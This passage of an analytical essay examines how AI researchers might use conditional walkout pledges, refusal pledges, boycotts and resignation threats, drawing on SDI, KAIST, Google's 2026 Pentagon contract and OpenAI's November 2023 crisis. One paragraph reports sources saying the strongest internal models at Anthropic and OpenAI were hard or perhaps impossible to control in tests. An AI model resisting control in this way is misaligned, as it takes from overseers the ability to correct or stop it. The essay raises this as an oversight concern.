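The public counts can also help identify signers. A manager who signed up and saw the count for "Org. C" rise by one would know which label belonged to the company. If the count rose again the day after a team meeting, the manager could guess who had signed. The site could publish rounded figures once a month to make this harder, but signers would then have less warning of a walkout. The proposer wanted the counts partly so that people could make plans.

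### False signatures and second thoughts

An escrow keeps names secret from outsiders but doesn't verify that signatories are sincere. An employer that wanted the names could ask loyal staff to sign until the count reached *N*. Requiring every lab to reach *N* helps, because one company acting alone could not unlock the list.

Managers at one lab could also encourage their staff to sign the pledge and then keep working, so that rivals lost their researchers for *K* months while their own lab lost nobody. Publishing the names would embarrass people who did this, but perhaps not enough to deter them. A safer pledge would let everybody return to work if, after the first week, too few signers at any one lab had stopped working.

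Signers also need a way to withdraw. The proposer wanted them to revoke their pledges if their circumstances changed, especially if they left the lab. Some would forget, so the site would need to check employment again every few months or its counts would include people who had left. Others would withdraw because the count was nearing *N* and the walkout looked likely to happen. Their employers could see the same count and would have time to offer raises or warn people against taking part. Organisers could close withdrawals once a lab reached, say, 90 per cent of *N*, but fewer people would sign a pledge they could not revoke.

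### One lab can block the rest

If each of the seven labs had an independent 80 per cent chance of reaching *N*, all seven would reach it only 21 per cent of the time. The real chances differ between labs. akrolsmir's copy of the letter has 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from all other employers. At least ten of those 18 worked for companies outside the proposer's seven, such as Thinking Machines and Microsoft. That leaves at most eight from xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek combined, so at least one of the three had no more than two. If the letter had been a pledge with *N* set at three, it would have failed.

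This slightly overstates the difficulty, since people in China had little reason to sign a letter to Washington. The proposer saw other obstacles in China, where lab researchers may face more government scrutiny than their Western colleagues, have fewer precedents for collective action, and risk more than their jobs. Including Alibaba and DeepSeek would in effect let the Chinese government decide whether researchers in California walked out. The proposer asked whether Western researchers would take part without the Chinese labs, but nobody has asked the researchers themselves.

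Organisers could leave out the labs least likely to join and keep the walkout short enough that those labs did not catch up. A commenter on the post estimated in May 2026 that Meta, xAI and DeepSeek were two to five months behind the leaders, and concluded that a year-long pause would need people from xAI. By that estimate, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could stop for two months without losing the lead. But two months is not long for safety research or legislation, and researchers who see little difference between the leading labs and the rest would not care about keeping the lead.

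### Lost pay and lost visas

The proposer did not ask anyone to resign, but accepted that people who walked out against their managers' wishes could lose their jobs, and that some could not afford months without pay. A support fund would help. If 500 researchers on $300,000 a year stopped work for six months, replacing their full salaries would cost $75 million. Paying each of them $8,000 a month for living costs would cost $24 million.

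Shares are harder to replace. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, had worked there for four months and would have received a first grant of shares after six, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, a previous employer. A new recruit without existing wealth would give up much more by leaving at the same stage, and even a short suspension of share awards could be expensive if the company's value were about to rise sharply.

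Researchers might keep their jobs if enough of them acted together. In the discussion under *Do you work at an AI lab?*, the poster argued that firing a group of expensive AI researchers would look too bad for a company to risk. That may be true of famous scientists in the first week of a walkout. Anyone else would be risking their job, and those with the most to lose include researchers who would also have to leave the country if they were fired.

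The proposer cited a tracker of AI talent suggesting that about two thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States studied elsewhere, mostly in China and India. Some have since become citizens or permanent residents. Those on an H-1B, a visa tied to a sponsoring employer, have up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor. US immigration rules do not treat striking as a breach of the visa in itself, but a striker who is dismissed still faces the 60-day limit.

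If *K* is three months or more, a dismissed visa holder would therefore run out of time to find a new sponsor before the walkout ended. The most likely new sponsors are other AI companies, and taking a capabilities job at one of them would break the pledge. Organisers could find universities and research institutes in advance that are willing to sponsor people, or advise visa holders to stay at work and do only safety research. They could also count visa holders separately, so a lab could reach *N* without them.

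### Whether automation weakens a walkout

A commenter also warned that, in the worst case, progress depends more on computing power and data than on researchers, so a lab could lose many of its staff and still improve its models by training bigger ones. The proposer replied that the labs were generally thought to still need their researchers, but conceded that "the window for researchers to have a major impact may be closing".

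Developments at Anthropic support this. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* described an internal test of whether the company's model, Claude, could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported that by November Claude was writing 90 per cent of Anthropic's code, and that the company thought a drastic acceleration was imminent.

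Code is only part of research, so a broader measure is more useful here. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reported that Claude was leading 26 per cent of Anthropic's model research and development in August, up from none in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a brief instruction, under human supervision. Anthropic plans to publish such measures regularly (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, 2026), so anyone planning a walkout could follow them.

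A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Let *s* be the share of research staff who stop work, and *a* the share of research that would go on without them. If the two kinds of work simply add up, a walkout of *K* months sets the lab back by

*K* × *s* × (1 − *a*) months.

If half of a lab's staff stop work for six months and AI can do none of the work alone, the lab loses three months. If AI can do 26 per cent of the work alone, the lab loses 2.2 months, and at 80 per cent it loses 0.6. On these assumptions, Anthropic's researchers lost about a quarter of their power to delay the company between February and August 2026.

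The assumptions may be wrong, because Claude still worked under supervision. If every project needs a person to choose its direction and check its results, losing half the people halves the research, no matter how much of the other work AI does. AI would then make a walkout more powerful for a time, since the lab would lose more work with each absent researcher. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). If research were one and a half times as fast, the lab would lose 4.5 months of research, measured at its pace before AI, in the same six-month walkout.

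People's own estimates of the speed-up do little to help choose between these pictures. In a survey by METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, respondents thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, compared with a 1.3-fold increase a year earlier. METR suspected that the highest estimates were too high, and its own staff gave lower ones than any other group. Most likely, researchers' leverage will hold up, or even grow, while AI still needs their direction, and then fall quickly once it doesn't. The results on choosing next steps suggest that the fall may come soon.

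A walkout could also make the labs less safe while it lasted. Huamani reported that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic in August. Mills's sources said the strongest internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI were difficult, and perhaps impossible, to control in tests. If the people directing those agents left, managers might keep the agents running with fewer people to watch them. The pledge would let safety staff stay, but at a lab where researchers supervise agents all day, capabilities work and oversight are often the same job. The pledge would therefore have to specify who stays to supervise or shut down the agents.

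The proposer concedes that time is running out for a walkout to work, which is a good argument for acting soon for people who already think the danger justifies one. Many others are waiting for clearer evidence of danger, which is likely to come from more capable models, whose development will depend less on researchers. One compromise is to sign now but make the walkout depend on a second condition, such as a serious accident. The signers would already be organised if that happened, but they might have little leverage left by then.

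Automation should do less damage to a walkout's political effect. Under *stop pushing the bus*, an older forum post, one commenter agreed that a strike by all AI researchers would gain time, but thought it unrealistic and worried that a smaller one might attract the wrong kind of attention. Another replied that even a smaller strike would strengthen the case for new policy, because researchers would be doing more than "making worried noises about safety". A walkout meant mainly to persuade governments could last six weeks instead of six months. Participants would lose far less pay, and the walkout would end before a dismissed visa holder's 60-day grace period ran out.

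## Promises to refuse a kind of work

Researchers who do not want to wait for a threshold number of signatures can make a refusal pledge, an unconditional public promise not to do, fund or support a certain kind of work. The promise binds each researcher immediately, however few others sign, so nobody has to decide again once enough people have signed.

People who sign a refusal pledge also risk making a sacrifice that achieves nothing, a risk that a threshold removes. They therefore tend to sign when they would give up little by refusing, or when they would think the work wrong whether or not their refusal stopped it. The target has reason to give way only if it needs the signers' skills or the respectability they lend it, and if so many have signed that it can't easily replace them.

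### Physicists and biologists who refused

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to shoot down nuclear missiles that critics called Star Wars. Two years later David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, began circulating a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", as Physics Today reported at the time. In a later version, which the American Physical Society has republished, the signers argued that anyone who took the money would lend their university's name to a programme that wanted prestigious participants to help win over Congress.

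By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. SDI official Simon Worden replied that only a small percentage of technical people had signed and that very little SDI research was basic research. The programme mostly needed engineers at companies and government laboratories, whom the pledge hardly reached. Colleagues of these engineers wrote to Congress instead, because laboratory staff seldom control where their money comes from and, for some, pledging would have meant promising to resign. A professor with other grants could refuse SDI money much more easily, though each refusal also left more of it for colleagues who applied.

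The pledge also went further than most physicists wanted. In a survey of 549 of them, 62 per cent opposed deploying SDI systems, but 77 per cent favoured basic laboratory research on the subject. Jack Ruina was deeply concerned about SDI's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged "extreme caution" in putting pressure on colleagues (Ruina). Congress gave Reagan less than he asked for, but SDI spending kept rising through the late 1980s. The programme survived until 1993, when the Clinton administration renamed it and cut back its aims.

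Biologists have had more success with narrower halts. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. They feared, among other things, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. Laboratories appear to have complied, though they were only postponing the work, which is much easier than giving it up. The halt lasted seven months, until about 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

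In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria. Their molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life, so the bacteria might evade immune defences. The scientists asked researchers not to try to make them and funders not to support the work. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells themselves. No one is publicly known to have built a mirror bacterium since, but the scientists had thought that was at least a decade away, so it is too early to tell whether the halt will hold.

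### The boycott of KAIST

In 2018 AI researchers threatened to boycott KAIST, South Korea's leading research university. KAIST had opened a centre for defence and AI on 20 February with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. The Korea Times reported that the partners would develop weapons able to find and destroy targets without human control. According to Hsu's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*, the newspaper's examples included an AI-based missile and armed quadcopters.

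Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, wrote to KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty against such weapons, also wrote to him. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hsu that as far as he knew neither got an answer. Walsh waited two weeks and then asked other researchers to join a boycott.

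In the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), 56 signers from 30 countries, including Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, declared that they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to any research project involving it. The boycott would last until Shin gave assurances that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control", so he knew exactly what he had to say to end it. The boycott was therefore conditional on KAIST's behaviour rather than on the number of signers.

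The boycott letter was due out on 4 April, and KAIST denied any intention to work on autonomous weapons as soon as a reporter asked, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018). Shin also promised that KAIST would do no research "counter to human dignity", including work on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Walsh consulted the other signers, and they ended the boycott on 9 April. In their announcement, reproduced in Conn's *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (2018), they called KAIST's commitment "swift and clear".

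KAIST had given up very little. It announced during the boycott that it would keep working with Hanwha and continue its defence research, as Park (2018) reported in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*. It dropped none of the centre's four main tasks, which were a command system, navigation for an unmanned submarine, a system for training pilots, and object-tracking software. Shin maintained that the centre had never meant to build autonomous weapons. The boycotters had therefore won either a promise not to do something KAIST had no plans to do or, if Shin was wrong, a statement of intent that they had no means of checking.

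There were some grounds for suspicion. At the opening, Hanwha Systems' chief executive had talked of combining AI with existing weapons systems. After the boycott began, KAIST described the company as an IT firm, and Park found that news of the opening had disappeared from the university's website. Submarine navigation and object tracking have peaceful as well as military uses, so the list of tasks does not settle whether the suspicion was justified. Walsh told reporters that KAIST had made "two significant concessions", according to the Taipei Times (2018), but also wondered how anyone could keep meaningful control of a submerged submarine that could not communicate.

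Russell thought this was the best outcome the boycotters could have hoped for, short of KAIST repudiating the contract. Several boycotters suggested monitoring the centre's work, but nobody seems to have published the results of any monitoring, so Hsu's title claims more than the evidence supports. The boycott may still have discouraged other universities from advertising similar projects, as Hsu expected, although a university could also decide to be more careful about what it publicises.

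KAIST had good reason to answer quickly. Its 60 professors working on AI needed foreign visitors and co-authors, and a statement was enough to satisfy the boycotters. Few of the signers can have lost much in the five days the boycott lasted. The roboticist Ronald Arkin called it "a bit extreme" to boycott a whole university over one laboratory (Crowder, 2018). But the boycott's breadth gave Shin a reason to act. The defence centre might not have missed a few visitors from Cambridge or Berkeley, but Shin, as president, had to answer to every department that would miss them.

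### The pledge against autonomous weapons

Three months later, many of the same people signed a promise about their own conduct. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, launched it in Stockholm on 18 July 2018. The institute reported that more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by then (Future of Life Institute, 2018). The number of signatures has since grown to 5,218.

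In the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*, the signers agree that nobody should let a machine decide to take a human life. They call on governments to pass laws against weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. Until such laws exist, the signers promise to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons.

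Google DeepMind signed as an organisation. Its three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, signed as individuals, and so did Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research. Other signers included Russell, Bengio, Walsh and Elon Musk.

Keeping the promise was easy for Google's staff at first, because the company's 2018 AI principles ruled out building AI for weapons. In February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing new principles without this prohibition. The pledge had no expiry date, so it still applied to the Google staff who had signed it.

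A researcher who designs the targeting system of an autonomous drone plainly breaks the pledge, but the wording also left unclear whether someone breaks it by improving a general-purpose model that their employer sells to an army, which might put it in a drone. The pledge did not specify who would decide such cases, or what a signer should do if their employer did work that the pledge ruled out.

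### Alex Turner's search for one indispensable person

Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to use the pledge in 2026 to stop Google from signing a contract with the Pentagon. In his first-hand account of the attempt, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he describes private conversations only in outline and warns readers to weigh these descriptions knowing that they cannot verify them.

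The campaign began after federal officers shot dead two people during immigration operations in January 2026. At first, Turner wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the agencies involved. In February the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Turner feared that this would include autonomous weapons and the mass profiling of dissidents, and began trying to stop Google from agreeing to it.

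Google had already ignored a large petition about its immigration contracts. Turner judged that Google would not care if 100 random research engineers quit either, because AI teams rely on a few people who are hard to replace. Perhaps ten such people would be enough, or even one. Turner settled on Dean, who had become Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of its Gemini models and had publicly criticised the immigration agency.

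Turner also thought a group of senior people would be easier to break up. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could offer the most senior members a $15 million retention bonus. If a few accepted, the rest would no longer know who was still committed, and would stay.

This reasoning fits the theory of pledges well. Suppose that a person values stopping the deal at *v*, would lose *c* by leaving, and sees a chance *q* that the company gives way to a threat to quit. If the company gives way, the person gains *v* and keeps the job. If it does not, the person leaves and loses *c*. The average gain from threatening is

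*q* × *v* − (1 − *q*) × *c*,

which is positive if *q* is greater than *c*/(*v* + *c*). With the values of 10 and 3 from the example of the 100 researchers, *q* has to be above 23 per cent. One of 100 engineers could hardly expect to succeed that often, but Google's chief scientist might, and would not have to guess what anyone else was going to do. The pledge makes the case for threatening stronger still. If Dean meant to keep it, and thought that the deal would break it, he would have to leave anyway once Google signed. Warning Pichai beforehand would then cost him little extra. In Turner's words, Dean had already agreed to quit "in a sense".

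The plan's weakness is that it depends entirely on Dean's answer. Turner tried to make it easier for him to say yes. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop a deal that crossed their red lines. Several senior employees signalled that they would take a firm stand if he did, which was in effect a conditional pledge that Dean alone could trigger.

### Dean, Russell and Hassabis

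Turner first wrote to Dean on 9 February, and Dean suggested emailing Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google Cloud. None of the three replied. Dean agreed to have lunch a few weeks later.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance or be treated as a risk to the military's supply chain. Turner was in Paris at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose steering committee Russell chairs. Turner asked Bengio for a public statement, but Bengio's office declined. Russell agreed to try. From the stage, he called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket" and spoke of polling the members on whether the association should defend Anthropic's right to refuse. Nearly everyone in the hall raised a hand in favour.

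The association's interim director, Mark Nitzberg, told Turner that Russell would sign a statement for the association if two thirds of members agreed, and a personal one if they did not. Turner paid $75 to join and vote. The poll never took place, and neither statement appeared. Nitzberg said that the association needed more time and had not decided which principle to cite. He added that it saw drawbacks in joining the news cycle and no longer needed to speak because Anthropic had spoken for itself.

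Russell had said that the poll depended on having enough time, and Turner accepts that two days may have been too few. But Google did not sign for another two months. During that time, Turner asked Nitzberg for private introductions to decision-makers at Google, which would have let Russell avoid a public quarrel with the government. The request was unsuccessful.

Dean went further than anyone else by publicly signing, on 9 March, a legal brief by AI professionals that supported Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Turner had approached him and had recruited 8 of the 18 signers from Google DeepMind. The New York Times later reported that Google employees' signatures had added to some officials' worry that the company might back out of a military contract. That report is the best evidence that the campaign affected the deal at all, and the effect was at most a delay.

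For the lunch on 17 March, Turner prepared a 25-page proposal, written on days off, so that Dean would have something specific to demand. It set out two standards:

- A person would have to exercise appropriate control each time a system using Google's AI selected and attacked a target. Missile defence was exempt.
- The AI could not turn bulk data into intelligence about individuals who were not already under investigation.

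The chief scientist would appoint a review body of seven senior staff to advise on each contract. Turner gave Google Cloud two of the seats and limited any delay to ten days, to make the plan tolerable to the people who sell such contracts. Pichai could overrule the body, but a yearly report to all AI staff would record that he had. Turner also included a few provisions so that Google could negotiate them away. A legal expert on the military use of AI called the proposal "actually pretty good".

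Turner suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner does not say what else they discussed. On 1 April, Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to more junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but said an answer would take months. Turner sent the senior staff further messages but received no evaluation.

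### The deal and the departures

News of Google's contract with the Pentagon broke on 27 April. The contract allowed the Pentagon to use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agreed that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google got no right to veto the government's decisions. Google also agreed to help adjust its safety filters when the government asked. Turner learned of the deal from a group chat at 11:45 that night, because Google had not announced it to staff.

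Turner resigned without another job and left on 9 June (Turner, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*). When he published his longer account in July, he knew of only one other person who had left over the contract, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, who had resigned with the words "Management has lost its moral compass". By August, several employees had publicly said they resigned because of the deal, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

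Dean announced on 5 August that he too was leaving, after 27 years, to found Discovery Loop with three colleagues. The company aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is a founding investor and will supply the new company's computing power, according to Fortune (2026). Dean said that Pichai had tried over several meetings to persuade the group to stay, and that they wanted the fun and freedom of a start-up. No public evidence connects his departure with the Pentagon deal. Turner acknowledged this in a note added to the essay, but welcomed the departure as honouring the pledge.

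That is generous to Dean. His work no longer supports Google's military contracts, at least directly, so he may now be keeping his promise. But a refusal puts pressure on an employer only if the employer knows the reason for it, and Dean left three months after Google signed the contract, on good enough terms for Alphabet to invest. His departure does show that Turner had chosen well, since Pichai badly wanted to keep Dean and Dean was willing to leave.

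### Did the signers break their promise?

Turner argues that people who signed the pledge and stayed at Google after the deal had three honest options: explain why staying was consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer held to it and why, or leave. Staying silent teaches governments and companies that such people will not act even when someone crosses their clearest line, which makes their next pledge less credible.

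A signer could object that a contract which fails to prevent autonomous weapons does not amount to support for them. Turner answers that Google gave up the means of finding out, and that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". The Pentagon openly wants autonomous weapons, and had asked for more money for them in 2026 than for the Marines. But the pledge does not define support. If supplying a general-purpose model counts, so might supplying cloud storage or office software, and thousands of signers would have broken the pledge without noticing. Reasonable people could disagree about what counts as support, so the least one could expect from a signer is Turner's first option, a public explanation.

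Some of the people Turner criticises may have been saving their political capital for a more important fight. This would explain why they avoided a public statement that would have used up much of it, but not why they would also refuse private help, such as an introduction, which would have used almost none. Turner's point is a good criticism of the association in Paris, but a weaker one of people who barely knew him and may have been using their influence in other ways. Turner learned that one senior person at Google, whom he does not name, was working hard to stop the deal.

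The argument for staying involved to keep influence matters more, because Hassabis has made it. After he failed to get an independent legal structure for DeepMind, he decided to build trust within Google so that he could help settle safety questions as they arose. Turner replies, "What steering?" If the safety-minded leaders could not get one binding restriction into this contract, it is hard to think of a case in which they would.

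The essay fairly reports one episode that counts against Turner's argument here. In February, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Google's official reason was a lack of resources, but the decision followed an internal ethics review. People inside Google could apparently still stop a project that was obviously a weapon. The April contract makes this influence harder to use because the Pentagon does not have to tell Google what it does with the model, so reviewers may never learn of uses they would object to.

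Turner is less convincing about what Dean could have achieved. He infers from the lack of binding terms that Dean never threatened to leave. Yet he concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his own proposal, and it might have rejected any binding terms. In that case, Dean's only effective demand would have been that Google sign nothing, at a time when the government was punishing Anthropic for its refusal. Pichai might have preferred to lose his chief scientist. Dean's staying on until August suggests that he made no such threat, or did not carry it out, but we cannot infer from it whether a threat would have worked.

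A commenter on the essay suggested that Google might be agreeing in public while privately planning to stall. Turner thought this unlikely because Google had promised to adapt its safety filters on request and none of its leaders seemed inclined to resist.

Dean, Russell and Hassabis do not appear to have answered the essay in public. The closest Hassabis has come is an earlier interview about the 2025 principles, in which he said that "nothing's changed about our principles". He argued that they had always required the benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm, and that Google had to work with governments because the world had become more dangerous. Turner points out that the old principles listed things Google would not do, and that Hassabis helped to remove the list. The 2018 pledge was meant to rule out some work in advance, which a promise to weigh up each case does not do.

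Management usually reassured staff by saying that the Pentagon would get only the same access to Google's commercial models as other customers. Turner suspects that the models will run on isolated military servers, where Google could not monitor them. This is a guess, but classified systems normally work this way.

Russell, Bengio and Hinton had all signed the 2018 KAIST boycott, which concerned a much smaller project than Google's contract. Walsh had given them a letter with one target and one demand, and opposing a Korean university carried little risk. In 2026 they would have had to oppose the American government at a few days' notice, with no letter ready to sign. The thousands who signed the weapons pledge shared a principle, but nobody was responsible for telling them when to act on it. Turner took on that job without any authority over the other signers, and now thinks society should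 rely on binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation, rather than on people of conscience standing firm.

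## The threat to resign together: OpenAI in November 2023

The largest known threat by AI researchers to resign together was over the dismissal of a chief executive, not over weapons or a slowdown. OpenAI's directors, who had a duty to put the company's mission ahead of its profits, dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. On Monday, 747 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors stepped down and reinstated him. Altman had his job back by Wednesday.

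OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise money, much of it from Microsoft, but the non-profit's board kept control. Investors had to accept that the founding charter came first, even if they lost money (Hetzner, 2023, *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*). In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University.

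Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, another founder, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable purpose. The jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, after the company's lawyers argued that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict therefore did not settle whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman. Participants had to answer questions about the dismissal under oath, but few were neutral. Sutskever, for example, still owned part of OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees.

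### From Friday to Wednesday

In *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and was waiting until most of the board was not "obviously friendly" with Altman. In the autumn of 2023 the three outside directors asked him for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. He used a disappearing email because he worried the memo would leak. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Toner testified that the board dismissed Altman over a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, and that there was "no one single cause" (Fortune, 2026).

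The four directors signed Altman's dismissal on 16 November and announced it the next day. They said only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company. Murati became interim chief executive. Sutskever testified that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

At one meeting over the weekend, the executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. The executives also argued that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever confirmed the exchange under oath, though he remembered only the gist of her answer.

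Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and other investors were meanwhile trying to get Altman rehired. According to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, Murati told a director on Sunday night that she planned to bring Altman back, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a founder of the streaming service Twitch. Soon afterwards Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI unit, and offered to take any OpenAI staff who wanted to join them.

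By late morning in New York on Monday, more than 500 people had signed the letter, according to Shontell (2023) in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reported that more than 95 per cent of the staff had signed by mid-afternoon. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* reported 747 signatures by the end of the day and said the directors were prepared to test whether people would really quit.

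Altman and the board settled late on Tuesday. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and Altman returned as chief executive, but not yet as a director. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined D'Angelo, who kept his seat although the staff had demanded that every director resign.

### A threat that bound nobody

InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quoted the signers' complaint that the directors had "never provided any written evidence" for their allegations. The signers said they were unable to work for "people that lack competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". The letter ended with their demands, which Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed. They wanted all the directors to resign after appointing two new lead independent directors,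 "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and reinstating Altman and Brockman.

The signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft, but also that they would "take this step imminently" unless the board gave in. The first statement alone would let them stay without breaking a promise. The letter set no date and, like the KAIST boycott, no threshold.

This vagueness helped the organisers because a researcher who would never have promised to move to Microsoft could still sign to put pressure on the board. Each signature on a firm pledge to resign would have alarmed the board more, but fewer people would probably have signed.

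Many signers did not want to go to Microsoft. Current and former employees later told Business Insider that the move had been a bluff, according to Wccftech. They considered Microsoft slow and bureaucratic, and some doubted that it would keep its verbal promise to match their pay, according to Best of AI's summary of the same report. A threat can still be credible when the people making it would hate to carry it out, as long as they would prefer that to living with defeat.

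### Why leaving looked better than losing

OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The offer was due to end in early December, and the money had not arrived. Thrive was going ahead on the assumption that Altman would return. Shontell judged that without him the deal was "as good as dead". One employee admitted that Altman was not the best chief executive, but said that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* repeated the remark.

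An example with invented figures shows how the share sale and Microsoft's offer worked together. Suppose an employee's shares are worth $2 million if Altman returns. If the board wins, the employee thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the shares will keep this value, and a 30 per cent chance that Microsoft will fully replace them for anyone who moves there.

| Outcome | Average value to the employee |
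|---|---|
| Altman returns to OpenAI | $2,000,000 |
| The board wins and the employee moves to Microsoft | $600,000 |
| The board wins and the employee stays at OpenAI | $200,000 |

This employee badly wants to avoid Microsoft but would still go there if the board won. On money alone, the threat to leave is credible whenever Microsoft is more likely to replace the employee's shares than the shares are to keep their value without Altman. Microsoft's promise could therefore be quite doubtful and still make the threat credible.

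Free riding was also less tempting here than for the 100 researchers who might refuse to work on a project. An OpenAI employee who didn't sign would still have profited from Altman's return, but signing required almost no sacrifice, so employees had little to gain by leaving it to others. Anyone who stayed after a mass departure would have owned shares in a company with almost no staff, so staying looked worse with each new signature.

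Microsoft and Salesforce, two of the world's biggest software companies, were competing to hire OpenAI's staff, an advantage few people planning a protest can count on. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reports that Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned.

Microsoft's offer also changed what the directors could achieve by holding out. Murati told Altman in a text message that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just did not want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most work as well as people can). Threatening to ruin a company is unlikely to frighten directors who think its ruin might serve its mission. But if the staff moved to Microsoft, the work would continue under Altman with no non-profit board above him. Karen Hao's history of the company, *Empire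 of AI*, puts similar weight on the offer, judging by the summary in Pedro Doria's wiki, because it gave employees a way out and took away the board's main means of control.

Some investors also considered legal action, and some talked of writing down their holdings to zero, apparently to make the directors give in. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that Toner later said a company lawyer had used an "intimidation" tactic on her. Hetzner credits the employees' threat to leave with ending the dispute. That is probably right, since the investors had tried all weekend to move the board and failed, but nobody can say what the letter would have achieved without the investors' financial pressure.

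### Who organised the letter, and who felt free to refuse

Murati's was the first signature on the employees' letter. Court exhibits in Field's *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* show that Altman knew about the letter before the board received it. He and Murati exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning, and in one he asked whether it was time to send it. Murati told Microsoft's technology chief that Sutskever had signed "our petition".

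Reports differ on who drafted the letter. Shontell understood that a venture capital firm had helped, while other reporting credited a group of long-serving employees, who had the most influence and the most money at stake. Both accounts may be true. Either way, the staff did not have to hide their organising from management. The chief technology officer, who had been running the company until the night before, went first, like the rioter in Granovetter's model who breaks a window before anyone else does.

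Murati's signature is also weak evidence of what she thought of Altman. She testified that he had misled her about whether a new model needed a safety review. Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports that she supported his return because she believed OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart. Toner said Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". In her own testimony, Toner complained that Murati never told her own team how much her evidence had influenced the board.

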